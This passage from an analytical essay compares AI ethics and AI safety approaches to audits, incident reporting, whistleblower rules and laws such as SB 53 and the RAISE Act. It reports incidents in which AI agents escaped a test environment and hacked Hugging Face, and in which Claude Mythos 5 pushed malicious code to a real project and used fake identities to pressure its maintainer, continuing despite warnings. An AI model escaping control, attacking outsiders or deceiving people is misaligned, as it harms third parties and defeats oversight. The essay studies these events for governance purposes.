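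Publishing an audit lets other people check it and act on it. AI safety researchers have a special reason for caution, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help an attacker. An auditor could publish the methods and the general conclusion and give the dangerous details only to a regulator. Ethics researchers could accept this exception, but they would have good reason to insist that it cover only information that is dangerous to publish, because a company might otherwise use it to hide embarrassing results about bias.

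Only some auditors can impose consequences. The UK Information Commissioner's Office fined TikTok in 2023 for misusing children's data, an example that *Can AI be Accountable?* takes from Birhane and colleagues' review. The usual sanction in AI safety has been a company's own commitment to delay or restrict a model that crosses a threshold. Unlike a fine, such a commitment can take effect before anyone is hurt. But the company that would lose money from the delay also decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

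### An early joint programme

Researchers had tried to combine the two communities' methods before the quarrel of 2023. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage and colleagues (2020) asked how AI developers could make claims that others can verify. Nearly 60 people from companies, universities and nonprofits wrote the report. They focused on claims that a system is safe, secure, fair or privacy-preserving, and did not rank these qualities.

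Their recommendations included third-party audits, red teaming, records of how a system was built and used, secure hardware, and shared reports of incidents. They also proposed "bias and safety bounties", payments to outsiders who find either kind of fault. Such bounties are an incompletely theorised agreement in practice, because the same office can receive reports of racial bias and of dangerous capabilities without anyone having to decide which field each belongs to.

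Brundage and colleagues regarded verifiable claims as only part of trustworthy development, and stressed that the existence and enforcement of laws also matter greatly. Their report gave people a way to check claims but let developers choose which claims to make, so a developer could make a verifiable claim about fairness and say nothing about safety, or the reverse.

### Incidents, flaws and whistleblowers

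An audit describes a system at one time, so people also need ways to report what goes wrong afterwards. Outsiders find many problems that a developer's staff miss. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) recommends adapting the system that software companies use for security flaws. Researchers would file reports in a standard format, developers would promise not to punish good-faith testing, and a coordinator would pass each report to every company whose model might have the same flaw. Sharing reports matters because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. Researchers who find stereotypes need much the same legal protection as those who find ways to extract instructions for a weapon.

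Reporting systems depend on a definition of what to report. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were seeking information for a task. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that California did not consider the break-in serious enough to require a report under SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced AI models.

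The wording of the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, helps explain why. Three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" require actual harm, such as death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A break-in by AI agents at another company's servers may fit none of the four if nobody is injured. SB 53 leaves out many near misses, which are some of the most useful incidents to study.

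The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that Bonta had served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September as part of a formal inquiry into the incident. He could investigate under his general powers even though the specialised reporting rule did not apply.

Some problems come to light only if employees speak. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage AI risks when they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, or a violation of the law. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Once an employee alleges retaliation, the employer bears the burden of proof. Winshell's *California AI Law Created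 Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) objects that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted. An engineer who discovers that a model treats women's loan applications unfairly would probably have to rely on other laws, because the unfair treatment does not endanger health or safety.

### The OpenAI dismissals

The Hugging Face incident also led to a dispute about what employees may tell an outside investigator. OpenAI brought in METR to examine the incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

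ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said its investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve people's ability to monitor AI, and he believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. In the same letter, the researchers said they feared the way people had communicated about the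 dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

The public accounts do not settle who is right. An employee trying to help an investigation could break a rule that protects legitimate company secrets. But even a justified dismissal can make other employees more cautious with an evaluator, and evaluators depend on candid staff to know which questions to ask. A company and its evaluator could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing, before the work starts, what employees may disclose and who resolves disputes. SB 53 offers limited help because it protects disclosures to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to private evaluators.

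### What four sets of rules require

Laws have begun to require parts of this procedure. The European Union, California, New York State and New York City each chose a different combination of who does the audit and which harms it covers.

| Rules | Who does the checking | Harms that the rules make mandatory | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, published in 2025 | The developer, in many cases with independent evaluators, and the EU's AI Office | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | Some summaries of developers' reports |
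| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer, with enforcement by the attorney general | Catastrophic risk | Safety frameworks and reports on new models |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The developer, with oversight by a state office | Catastrophic risk | No evidence of compliance yet |
| New York City's hiring law, enforced since July 2023 | An independent auditor whom the employer or vendor appoints | Unequal outcomes by sex, race and ethnicity | Audit summaries, where employers post them |

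The EU code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Developers who sign it commit to having independent evaluators test these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. They send their main reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where this helps people assess or reduce the risks. The public can therefore learn little from a company's signature about how well it complies.

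SB 53 requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it does not require an independent audit. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using outside assessors, and the report on each new model must state how far they were involved. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. National Law Review puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

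The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers weapons, models that evade control, and cyberattacks and some crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. The single-incident requirement excludes a hiring model that treats millions of people slightly unfairly. It also excludes most of the accumulative risk that Kasirzadeh describes, in which many smaller harms weaken society.

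*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the general approach. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. The resulting evidence can inform stricter laws later. But the paper also argues that California needs better arrangements for evaluating models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face case supports the second point. Companies' incident reports are also exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

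New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the act closer to California's law and gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules. A new office in the department will oversee developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* reports that developers must disclose a qualifying incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Fisher Phillips contrasts the act's focus on catastrophic harm with most state AI laws and proposals, which deal with bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that Illinois has since passed a law on advanced models.

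New York City's Local Law 144 requires the most recognisable audit of the four. Before an employer uses certain automated tools to select candidates, an independent auditor must compare how often the tool favours people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must then post a summary and notify candidates. The law does not require the tool to pass the audit. It also leaves out age and disability, and it applies only if the employer decides that the tool largely replaces human judgement.

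Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, sent student investigators to the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The missing reports do not prove that the other employers broke the law, since some may not have used automated hiring tools and others may have concluded that the law did not cover theirs. An outsider cannot tell these employers from ones that ignored the law. A regulator enforcing mandatory audits of advanced AI would therefore need a list of the systems it is supposed to supervise.

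### The Paris Call

Governments and companies made similar promises internationally on 9 November 2026, when French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. In the text published by the Dutch government, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating advanced models, to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format, and to sharing warnings about serious incidents. Governments are to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, and developers are to be able to shut down models under their control.

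The published lists of signatories differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, while the Dutch government's list has nine countries, including Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies. Timing may explain part of the difference, since Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reported that the declaration was still open to new signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are on both lists. According to Stanciuc, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and the French group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak.

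The wording supports CeSIA's complaint. One passage commits signatories to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", but developers specifically promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence also includes "as appropriate". The declaration sets no common limit on risk. Although it is concrete about incident reports and publication, it is vague about who decides that an audit is necessary. This vagueness is close to the failure that Maas and Stix warned about.

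The declaration also focuses more on AI safety than on AI ethics. It gives particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons, growing autonomy and loss of control, and does not mention discrimination. Three of the four civil society groups that Anadolu Agency lists as signatories, LawZero, SaferAI and AI Safety Connect, work on AI safety. The fourth, Ifri, is an international relations think tank. Ethics researchers can welcome independent evaluation and whistleblower protection, but they would have to campaign separately for audits of the harms they study.

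### The quarrel over what to audit

Even if the two communities agree that companies should face audits, they still have to decide which harms an audit must cover, and that decision may revive their dispute over priorities.

This happened during the drafting of the EU code. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory would have to assess. A later draft moved it to a list of risks that developers could consider, and civil rights groups protested that fundamental rights should not be optional. The final code does not include discrimination among the four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

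A legal argument supports this choice. The AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but much simpler systems can discriminate too. Whether a model discriminates also depends on how an employer or bank uses it, so a regulator may do better to inspect that use. However, the act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes effects on fundamental rights that can spread at scale. If thousands of employers build their tools on one biased model, each may see only a few doubtful decisions, and the developer is in the best position to find the common cause.

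The code kept some provisions on fundamental rights. When developers look for risks beyond the four, they must consider risks to these rights, and the code gives non-discrimination as an example. They must also report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A developer may therefore have to report discrimination after it happens, even if the code did not require testing for it beforehand. This is unsatisfactory for ethics researchers, who have long complained that institutions act only after marginalised people have been harmed.

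The objection is largely correct. Three of the four sets of rules, and the Paris Call, give priority to catastrophic or systemic risks, while New York City's law deals only with discrimination. Legislators have applied similar procedures to separate lists of harms, so safety and ethics researchers can both support audits without ever working on the same one. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find a similar difference in research on governance. In ethics papers, the main purpose of governance is to assign liability and maintain accountability, while in safety papers it is to keep systems robust and reliable.

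Some parts of the procedure, however, do not depend on the list. Rights of access, legal protection for outside testers, independence rules and public registers help people investigate any harm. The coalition behind SB 53 also suggests that a broader bargain is possible. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill's sponsors were Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The bill combined rules on advanced models with a plan for CalCompute, a public computing service intended to expand "safe and equitable AI research". A group concerned mainly with economic power and a group worried about catastrophe could therefore support it for different reasons.

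To unite the two communities, mandatory audits would have to cover the harms that concern each of them. Concessions that are optional under layered evaluation would then become legal duties. A regulator could reject a model over discrimination that threatens nobody's life, and developers would have to test for dangers that some ethics researchers consider unlikely. Both communities would also have to stop treating each other's concerns as distractions, at least when advising legislators. If the audits covered only one community's concerns, the other would have little reason to defend the system when a company attacks it.

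### False assurance

A bad audit can be worse than none. *Can AI be Accountable?* repeats a warning by Birhane and colleagues about audit-washing, in which powerful organisations use audits to look accountable without being accountable. Audits can also reinforce unequal power, for example when a company decides which complaints deserve an investigation.

Both communities have reason to worry about false assurance. An employer in New York City could advertise its hiring tool as audited even if nobody had tested it for disability or age bias. A developer could give evaluators only a few days with a model and then publish a reassuring safety report, and readers might take the evaluators' failure to find a dangerous capability as proof that none exists. Under SB 53, a company could comply fully with an undemanding framework that it wrote itself.

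One reply is for auditors to make narrower claims. Following Brundage and colleagues, an auditor would certify that a particular version passed particular tests under particular conditions, and would list what nobody had tested. This makes the audit more accurate, but a busy customer or politician may still remember only that the system passed.

Singer and colleagues' reasoning suggests a second reply, that even an imperfect system produces evidence for a better one. A published framework gives critics something to quote, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's. California also requires an annual review of which developers and models its law should cover. This reply is persuasive only if legislators use the evidence, and some may instead treat the existing audit as proof that they have already dealt with the problem.

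An audit's value also depends on what it replaces. Without audits, companies would still call their products safe and fair, and outsiders would have even less information to check those claims against. A weak audit that adds information is probably better than none. But if passing it protects a company from lawsuits, or gives a regulator an excuse not to inspect, people affected by the system may lose a stronger remedy than they gain. Legislators can guard against this by stating that a completed audit is no defence if the system causes harm, and by letting regulators reopen the audit when new evidence appears.

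## Three cases under the four framings

Each of the four proposals looks strongest on the examples its supporters choose, so this section compares them on the same three cases. In the first, a government used a simple score that disadvantaged foreign residents. In the second, an AI agent attacked a software project during a government security test. In the third, which is hypothetical, one government or company has sole use of a model far stronger than any rival's, and the model works exactly as intended. Audit is a mechanism, not a theory of what is wrong with AI, but it is included because people who rely on it still have to decide what went wrong. The proposers did not write about these cases, and most of what follows extends their reasoning.

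### A welfare score in the Netherlands

During the 2010s the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefits by their risk of error or fraud. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International later reported that they could not see why those applications had scored so high. Families wrongly accused of fraud lost their benefits and often had to repay large sums, sometimes over a missing signature. The scandal also involved harsh repayment rules and other investigations that singled out families with foreign backgrounds. The government resigned over it in January 2021.

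The agency framing applies only weakly to the Dutch case. Chan and colleagues distinguish agentic systems from those in earlier research on automated decisions because agentic systems work out for themselves how to do a task and can make decisions in an open-ended environment over a long time. The Dutch model did a little of the first and none of the second. The idea of direct impact is still useful for asking how much the officials' checks were worth when they didn't know what they were checking for. A researcher could compare officials' decisions with and without the score, and the first remedy would be to give officials the reasons for a score and more time. The choice of inputs and the repayment rules would come later, although even careful officials could still have investigated far too many foreigners.

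Layered evaluation would probably have exposed the discrimination early. Evaluators would have attributed it to the combination of score, official and repayment rule, which a test of the model alone cannot reveal. They would have started by comparing how often the model wrongly flagged citizens and non-citizens, because the records already existed. Then they would have studied whether officials deferred to high scores. The effects on family debt and on trust in the state would have taken years to measure, and who should answer for them would have remained unsettled.

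For someone concerned with power, the cause is that the state could take money from people who had no effective way to object. This is unequal power in the AI Now Institute's broad sense, rather than control of the AI industry. The evidence would be in the legislation, the instructions to officials and the outcomes of appeals. The first step would be to suspend repayments and give families reasons and a proper hearing. Improving the model could wait, because the same repayment rules would still have applied with a fairer score.

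An auditor would blame the lack of an independent check while the model was in use, and would compare its inputs and decisions with discrimination law. The Dutch data protection authority eventually made that comparison. It found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021. By then the government had fallen, and because one public body was fining another, the money stayed within the state. An auditor would first demand that the tax authority remove citizenship from the model. An audit can easily postpone, or never reach, the question of whether the state should score families for fraud at all.

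### A security test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks. It had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to find out the most they could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, including 10 runs in which an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

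In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test. It then created fake identities to press a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the project, to accept the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, and the maintainer refused it. UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and ended all the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

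The test's design contributed to the attack. In some runs the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, so the agent had no legitimate way to succeed. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. But an agent also took unsanctioned action in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

Anthropic and AISI each replayed the most serious run without internet access. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures. From early points in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays. This fell to 13 per cent when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of replays, and in 5 per cent when the edited transcript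 showed that the developers were real. Anthropic tentatively attributes this to a kind of "momentum".

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's replays, which began just before the model submitted the code. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of the model's earlier work, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. Yet with about four additions, when asked directly, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. A further section telling it not to attack reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 samples.

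A warning worked in Anthropic's early replays and failed in AISI's later ones. Anthropic changed the model's reasoning before the attack began, whereas AISI added facts after the model had settled on its plan. Either the timing or the type of change could explain the different results. The lesson for someone designing controls is probably to require approval before an agent first acts on the outside world, because a warning halfway through may come too late.

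The four approaches lead to different investigations. All the entries in this table are inferences.

| Approach | Main cause | Evidence to collect | First step | Left until later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | The system pursued a goal with no set method and no person between it and the internet | Replays that vary what the model knows and when | Human approval for actions that affect outsiders | The duties of the institute that ran the test |
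| Layered evaluation | A test of capability turned into an interaction with people | How often maintainers accept malicious code with false endorsements | Controlled studies of human reviewers | Effects on trust in open-source software |
| Power | A company and a public body exposed outsiders to a risk they had not accepted | Who approved the conditions, and what pressures shaped the model's training | Limits on tests that can affect people who did not consent | Why the model reasoned as it did |
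| Audit | The evaluator had weak controls and no live monitoring | Settings, instructions, logs and the model's full reasoning | Independent review and binding rules for tests | A general theory of why models misbehave |

Agency fits this case best, since all four of Chan and colleagues' characteristics are present. But a wider experiment suggests that agency is not enough to predict the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated scenarios with similar tasks and tools. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and Mythos 5.1, a later model from Anthropic, in 0.3 per cent. The models had much the same freedom, so most of this difference must come from something else, such as their training or ability to recognise a test.

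Someone using layered evaluation would also be wary of the low scores. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm it might do. Newer Anthropic models suspected that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. A score near zero could therefore mean restraint, inability or recognition of the test. Evaluating the interaction layer would also mean asking how many maintainers would have approved the code. Neither organisation's replays addressed this, and one refusal is little evidence.

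Of the four framings, power explains this case least. A public institute designed the test, and models from more than one company behaved similarly. Commercial pressure may have influenced how companies trained the models, and Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning that helps a model finish its task. They found 15 kinds of invalid argument that the maintainer was simulated, and none that the maintainer was real. But a model from a small nonprofit could learn the same habit. The power framing does draw attention to the maintainers, who had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

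The case is awkward for supporters of audit because the incident happened during an outside evaluation of the kind they want. Switching off the filters made the test both more informative and more dangerous. AISI then investigated its own test, working closely with the company whose model caused the incident. Both had reputations to protect, so the review AISI has asked METR to carry out matters. The investigation also supports Casper and colleagues' case for deep access, because Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on the models' full written reasoning and say they could not have understood the incident without it.

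### A model that does what its owner wants

Suppose one government or company has sole use of a model that is far better than any other at hacking, planning and persuasion. The model follows its owner's instructions faithfully. The owner has broken no law, and nobody has been hurt yet.

The power framing directly addresses this kind of case. Under it, the danger is the owner's exclusive control, whatever the owner intends today. An investigator would ask who can give the model instructions, who could refuse to carry them out, and how soon a rival might catch up. The first step would be to spread control, for instance by giving several institutions access, as Davidson and colleagues propose. Further work on the model's reliability could wait and might make matters worse, because a more dependable model would be more useful to a would-be dictator.

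The agency framing recognizes the danger in this case but doesn't measure it. Chan and colleagues warn that agentic systems could concentrate power, but their four characteristics of agency don't cover who controls a system. The model would have the same characteristics if 20 rivals owned identical copies, though the danger would be quite different. Someone using their framework would look for important tasks that the model performs without people, and would first put people back into the most sensitive ones. That helps only if those people can refuse, and the owner would probably choose them. Only later would someone using the framework ask who should own the model. In discussing military competition, Chan and colleagues also suggest that limiting highly autonomous systems to a few technologically advanced users may be easier than banning them. Such a policy might slow a race, but it would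 also bring the world closer to this case.

The model would do very well at the capability and interaction layers, because it is accurate and its users are satisfied. Evaluators would find a problem only at the systemic layer, where other companies, parties or states are becoming more dependent on the owner. They would begin with forecasts and take direct measurements only after the owner had used the model widely. By then, the owner might be strong enough to ignore them. Weidinger and colleagues would give governments much of the responsibility for this layer, so a government that owned the model would be evaluating itself.

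An ordinary audit would miss the case. The auditor would compare the model with its stated purpose, find no departures to correct, and certify the model. Concerns about the owner would fall outside the audit's scope, and the certificate might then help the owner persuade others to rely on the model.

### Where a second framing helps

Someone using the agency framing alone would miss the discrimination in the Dutch case, but adding audit would largely fix this. An auditor would find that the model used citizenship as an input, and one who also considered agency would ask whether officials were exercising judgement. Combining agency with power is less reliable here. It would explain why families could not object, but a campaigner could win them better appeals without discovering why the model had selected them.

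The power framing barely covers the AISI test, and the agency framing covers most of what it leaves out. Their remedies are compatible, since an institute can seek consent from people a test might affect and also require approval for an agent's actions.

For the sole-use model, auditors need the power framing to know what to look for. They could check who gives the model instructions, whether it has a hidden loyalty, and whether the owner keeps tamper-proof records. The power framing also needs audit, because a demand to limit someone's power achieves little if nobody can verify compliance. Combining the two fails if the owner can dismiss the auditor or, as a government might, change the law under which the auditor works. Inspection would have to begin before the owner gained that much power, and more than one institution would have to support it.

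Agency and power together cover a central cause in all three cases, but the recommendations that follow from them can conflict. Preventing another attack like the one in the AISI test might mean restricting access to the most capable agents, while preventing exclusive control means widening it. Using both framings can therefore help people find more problems without helping them agree on what to do first.

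### What each community would rank lower

The table below lists the concessions on priorities that the cases suggest. It names the proposer when an entry rests on a proposer's text. The other entries are inferences.

| Framing | AI ethics would rank lower | AI safety would rank lower |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Simple scores already in use (inference) | Catastrophe as the main reason to study agents (Chan and colleagues, who stress harm to marginalised people); misuse of an obedient model (inference) |
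| Layered evaluation | Redress that does not wait for measurement (inference) | Capability tests as sufficient proof of safety (Weidinger and colleagues) |
| Power | Technical repairs to an individual score (inference) | Alignment of individual systems as a sufficient goal (Kulveit and colleagues) |
| Audit | The question of whether a system should exist (inference) | Dangers that nobody can yet turn into a test (inference) |

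Work that ranks lower still has value, and Chan and colleagues never ask ethics researchers to abandon their work on automated decisions. But a researcher who spends the year studying agents that write software can't also spend it studying welfare scores.

The entries based on proposers' texts are all in the AI safety column. Weidinger and colleagues and Kulveit and colleagues both argue against a narrow technical view of safety, so they say plainly what its supporters should stop believing. Readers mostly have to infer from the cases what AI ethics would give up. The proposals therefore seem to require fewer concessions from ethics researchers than they would in practice, and an ethics researcher who accepted one might discover those concessions only when choosing the next project.

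Under the audit framing, both communities would also have to postpone their argument about principles, as in the kind of agreement that Maas and Stix describe. This would be hard for an ethics researcher who thinks a benefits agency should not score families at all, since helping to design the audit could look like approval of the score.

### Why a shared list does not give a shared order

Members of a panel drawn from both communities could agree that all three cases belong on a list of AI harms and still rank them differently. Simple arithmetic shows how.

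Suppose that a welfare score is certain to harm 30,000 people, and that a sole-use model might harm 300 million people equally badly, with probability *p*. If every person counts the same, the expected harms are equal when

30,000 = 300,000,000 × *p*

so *p* is 1 in 10,000. A panel member who puts the probability at 1 in 100 will consider the sole-use model 100 times more important. One who puts it at 1 in a million will consider it 100 times less important. Neither has made a mistake in the calculation, and neither needs to deny that the other's harm belongs on the list.

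Values can also change the order. If a member gives ten times as much weight to harm that falls on people who are already disadvantaged, and applies this only to the welfare score, the break-even probability rises to 1 in 1,000. The two members above would keep the same order, because their estimates are so far from the threshold. But someone who thinks the probability is 1 in 2,000 would put the sole-use model first without the extra weight and the welfare score first with it. Bristow and colleagues give two explanations for the divide, a factual disagreement and different values. The factual disagreement usually decides the order for people with extreme estimates, but values can decide it for those in between.

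The calculation assumes that each victim suffers equally, which is rarely true. A wrongful debt and the loss of political freedom are different injuries, and people disagree about how many of one would equal the other. They also disagree about whether an irreversible harm is one that society cannot correct or one from which the victim cannot recover. A safety researcher might point out that a state can compensate its victims as long as it still has courts, whereas a regime with an unbeatable model might last for generations. An ethics researcher could reply that compensation does not give a family back the years it spent in debt.

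People can read the same results from the AISI test and still disagree about whether the evidence suffices. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and AISI found much less of this behaviour in newer models. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI could not rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. People can also disagree about the incident itself. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and observed a few events under unusual conditions, which will matter to someone who wants to see actual victims before giving a harm priority. However, one alert maintainer kept the code from reaching users, and someone who treats a near miss as a warning will focus on that.

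None of the four framings deals with all these differences. The agency framing helps most with probability. If researchers can measure how much freedom people give AI systems and how often those systems exceed their instructions, they can compare forecasts with what happens. But the framing gives no reason to put a disadvantaged victim ahead of anyone else, and it is little help in estimating how likely an owner is to misuse an obedient model.

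Layered evaluation is better at showing how severe a harm is and who bears it, especially if evaluators report results by group. It can also narrow disputes about evidence, since we would learn more from an experiment with real maintainers than from one refusal. It doesn't determine how much weight to give each group, and it reveals little about catastrophes that have never happened.

The power framing draws attention to who bears a harm and whether they can undo it. People have some chance of correcting a mistake if they can appeal, vote or switch to another provider, and much less if they depend on the only provider. The framing does not settle disputes about probability, and a coalition would face them again when deciding whether a regulator should first inspect benefits agencies or the laboratory with the strongest model.

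Audit can settle what counts as enough evidence for a particular decision, because both communities can agree on a test and a pass mark before they know the result. This also makes it harder for either side to raise its standard of proof after an unwelcome finding. In the panel's calculation, though, an auditor could confirm that the score harmed 30,000 people but could not supply *p*.

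## Which framings each community has accepted

People can cite a paper without accepting its argument, and a company can follow a rule that its engineers consider pointless. To judge how far a community has accepted a framing, it helps to distinguish four grades of acceptance:

- **Citation:** researchers mention the framing, perhaps only in a survey of related work.
- **Endorsement:** they argue that it is right, at least in part.
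- **Adoption:** they use it as a method in their own research, or a company or government makes it a rule.
- **Changed practice:** someone acts differently because of it, for example by holding back a model or selecting different papers for a conference.

The grades need not come in this order. Maas and Stix, for example, recommend agreements in which people adopt a rule without endorsing one another's reasons for it.

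A community can appear to have accepted a framing when it only uses the same words. "Alignment" is a central term in AI safety, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found papers that use it for the direction of mathematical updates during training, or for how closely a model's decisions match a person's. Researchers in the two communities can also reach the same view independently, so agreement does not show that either community got it from the other.

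### How often researchers engage with the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have the broadest evidence on whether the two communities discuss each other. For AI ethics, they used the complete proceedings of FAccT (942 papers) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (833) since 2018. For AI safety, they started from the collection they had built for *AI Safety for Everyone* and added work from 35 laboratories and from individual researchers. The 3,555 papers run to July 2025.

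OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Luna scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and on integration. A paper that never addresses the other field gets 1 for engagement, and one that is mainly about the other field's positions gets 4. For integration, a paper gets 1 if it stays within its own field's framing, and 4 if it builds a problem definition, method or proposal that serves both fields. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, and the two scores together place a paper in one of the four modes of engagement. Nineteen papers were left out because their full text could not be found.

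| Mode | AI ethics papers | AI safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | 1.36% | 2.71% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | 1.19% | 2.14% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | 1.48% | 0.34% | 32 |

To check the model's scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves: the 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rarer modes, and 100 that it had called disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was not high, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and revised their own scores if they found the reasons convincing. This raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62, but the earlier figures better measure independent agreement.

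The main result is still robust. Even if the model had missed 200 papers that engage with the other field, about nine in ten papers would still be disengaged. The counts for the rarer modes are less reliable. If 1 per cent of the papers labelled disengaged were mislabelled, about 34 papers are missing from the other three modes, which is a fifth of their combined total. A check of 100 papers could easily miss an error rate that low.

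Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also assign each paper to a field by its venue. Chan and colleagues presented their paper on agency at FAccT, so it counts as AI ethics, although several of its authors came from a safety research centre. Safety researchers may therefore have written some of the 21 ethics papers that bridge the fields.

About 40 per cent of AI safety papers refer to AI ethics at least once, while 25 per cent of AI ethics papers refer to AI safety. Among papers that refer to the other field, the share that bridge the two is nearly the same, at 5.4 per cent for safety and 4.8 per cent for ethics. The higher overall rate of bridging in AI safety therefore comes mostly from more frequent references, most of which are superficial.

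The communities differ more in how often they attack each other, with confrontation more than four times as common in ethics papers as in safety papers. One ethics paper calls worries about loss of control extremely premature, arguing that a system has to work before it can work too well. One safety paper rejects building machines that reason ethically and calls for machines that are inherently stable and safe. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh observe that much of the dispute is about how capable AI can become, and less of it is about moral values. Bristow and colleagues likewise traced much of the divide to a factual question.

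The wording of the two sets of papers has become more similar, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble the average ethics paper. This could reflect convergence, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that writing tools based on language models may be making scientific prose more uniform.

### Where the engaged papers meet

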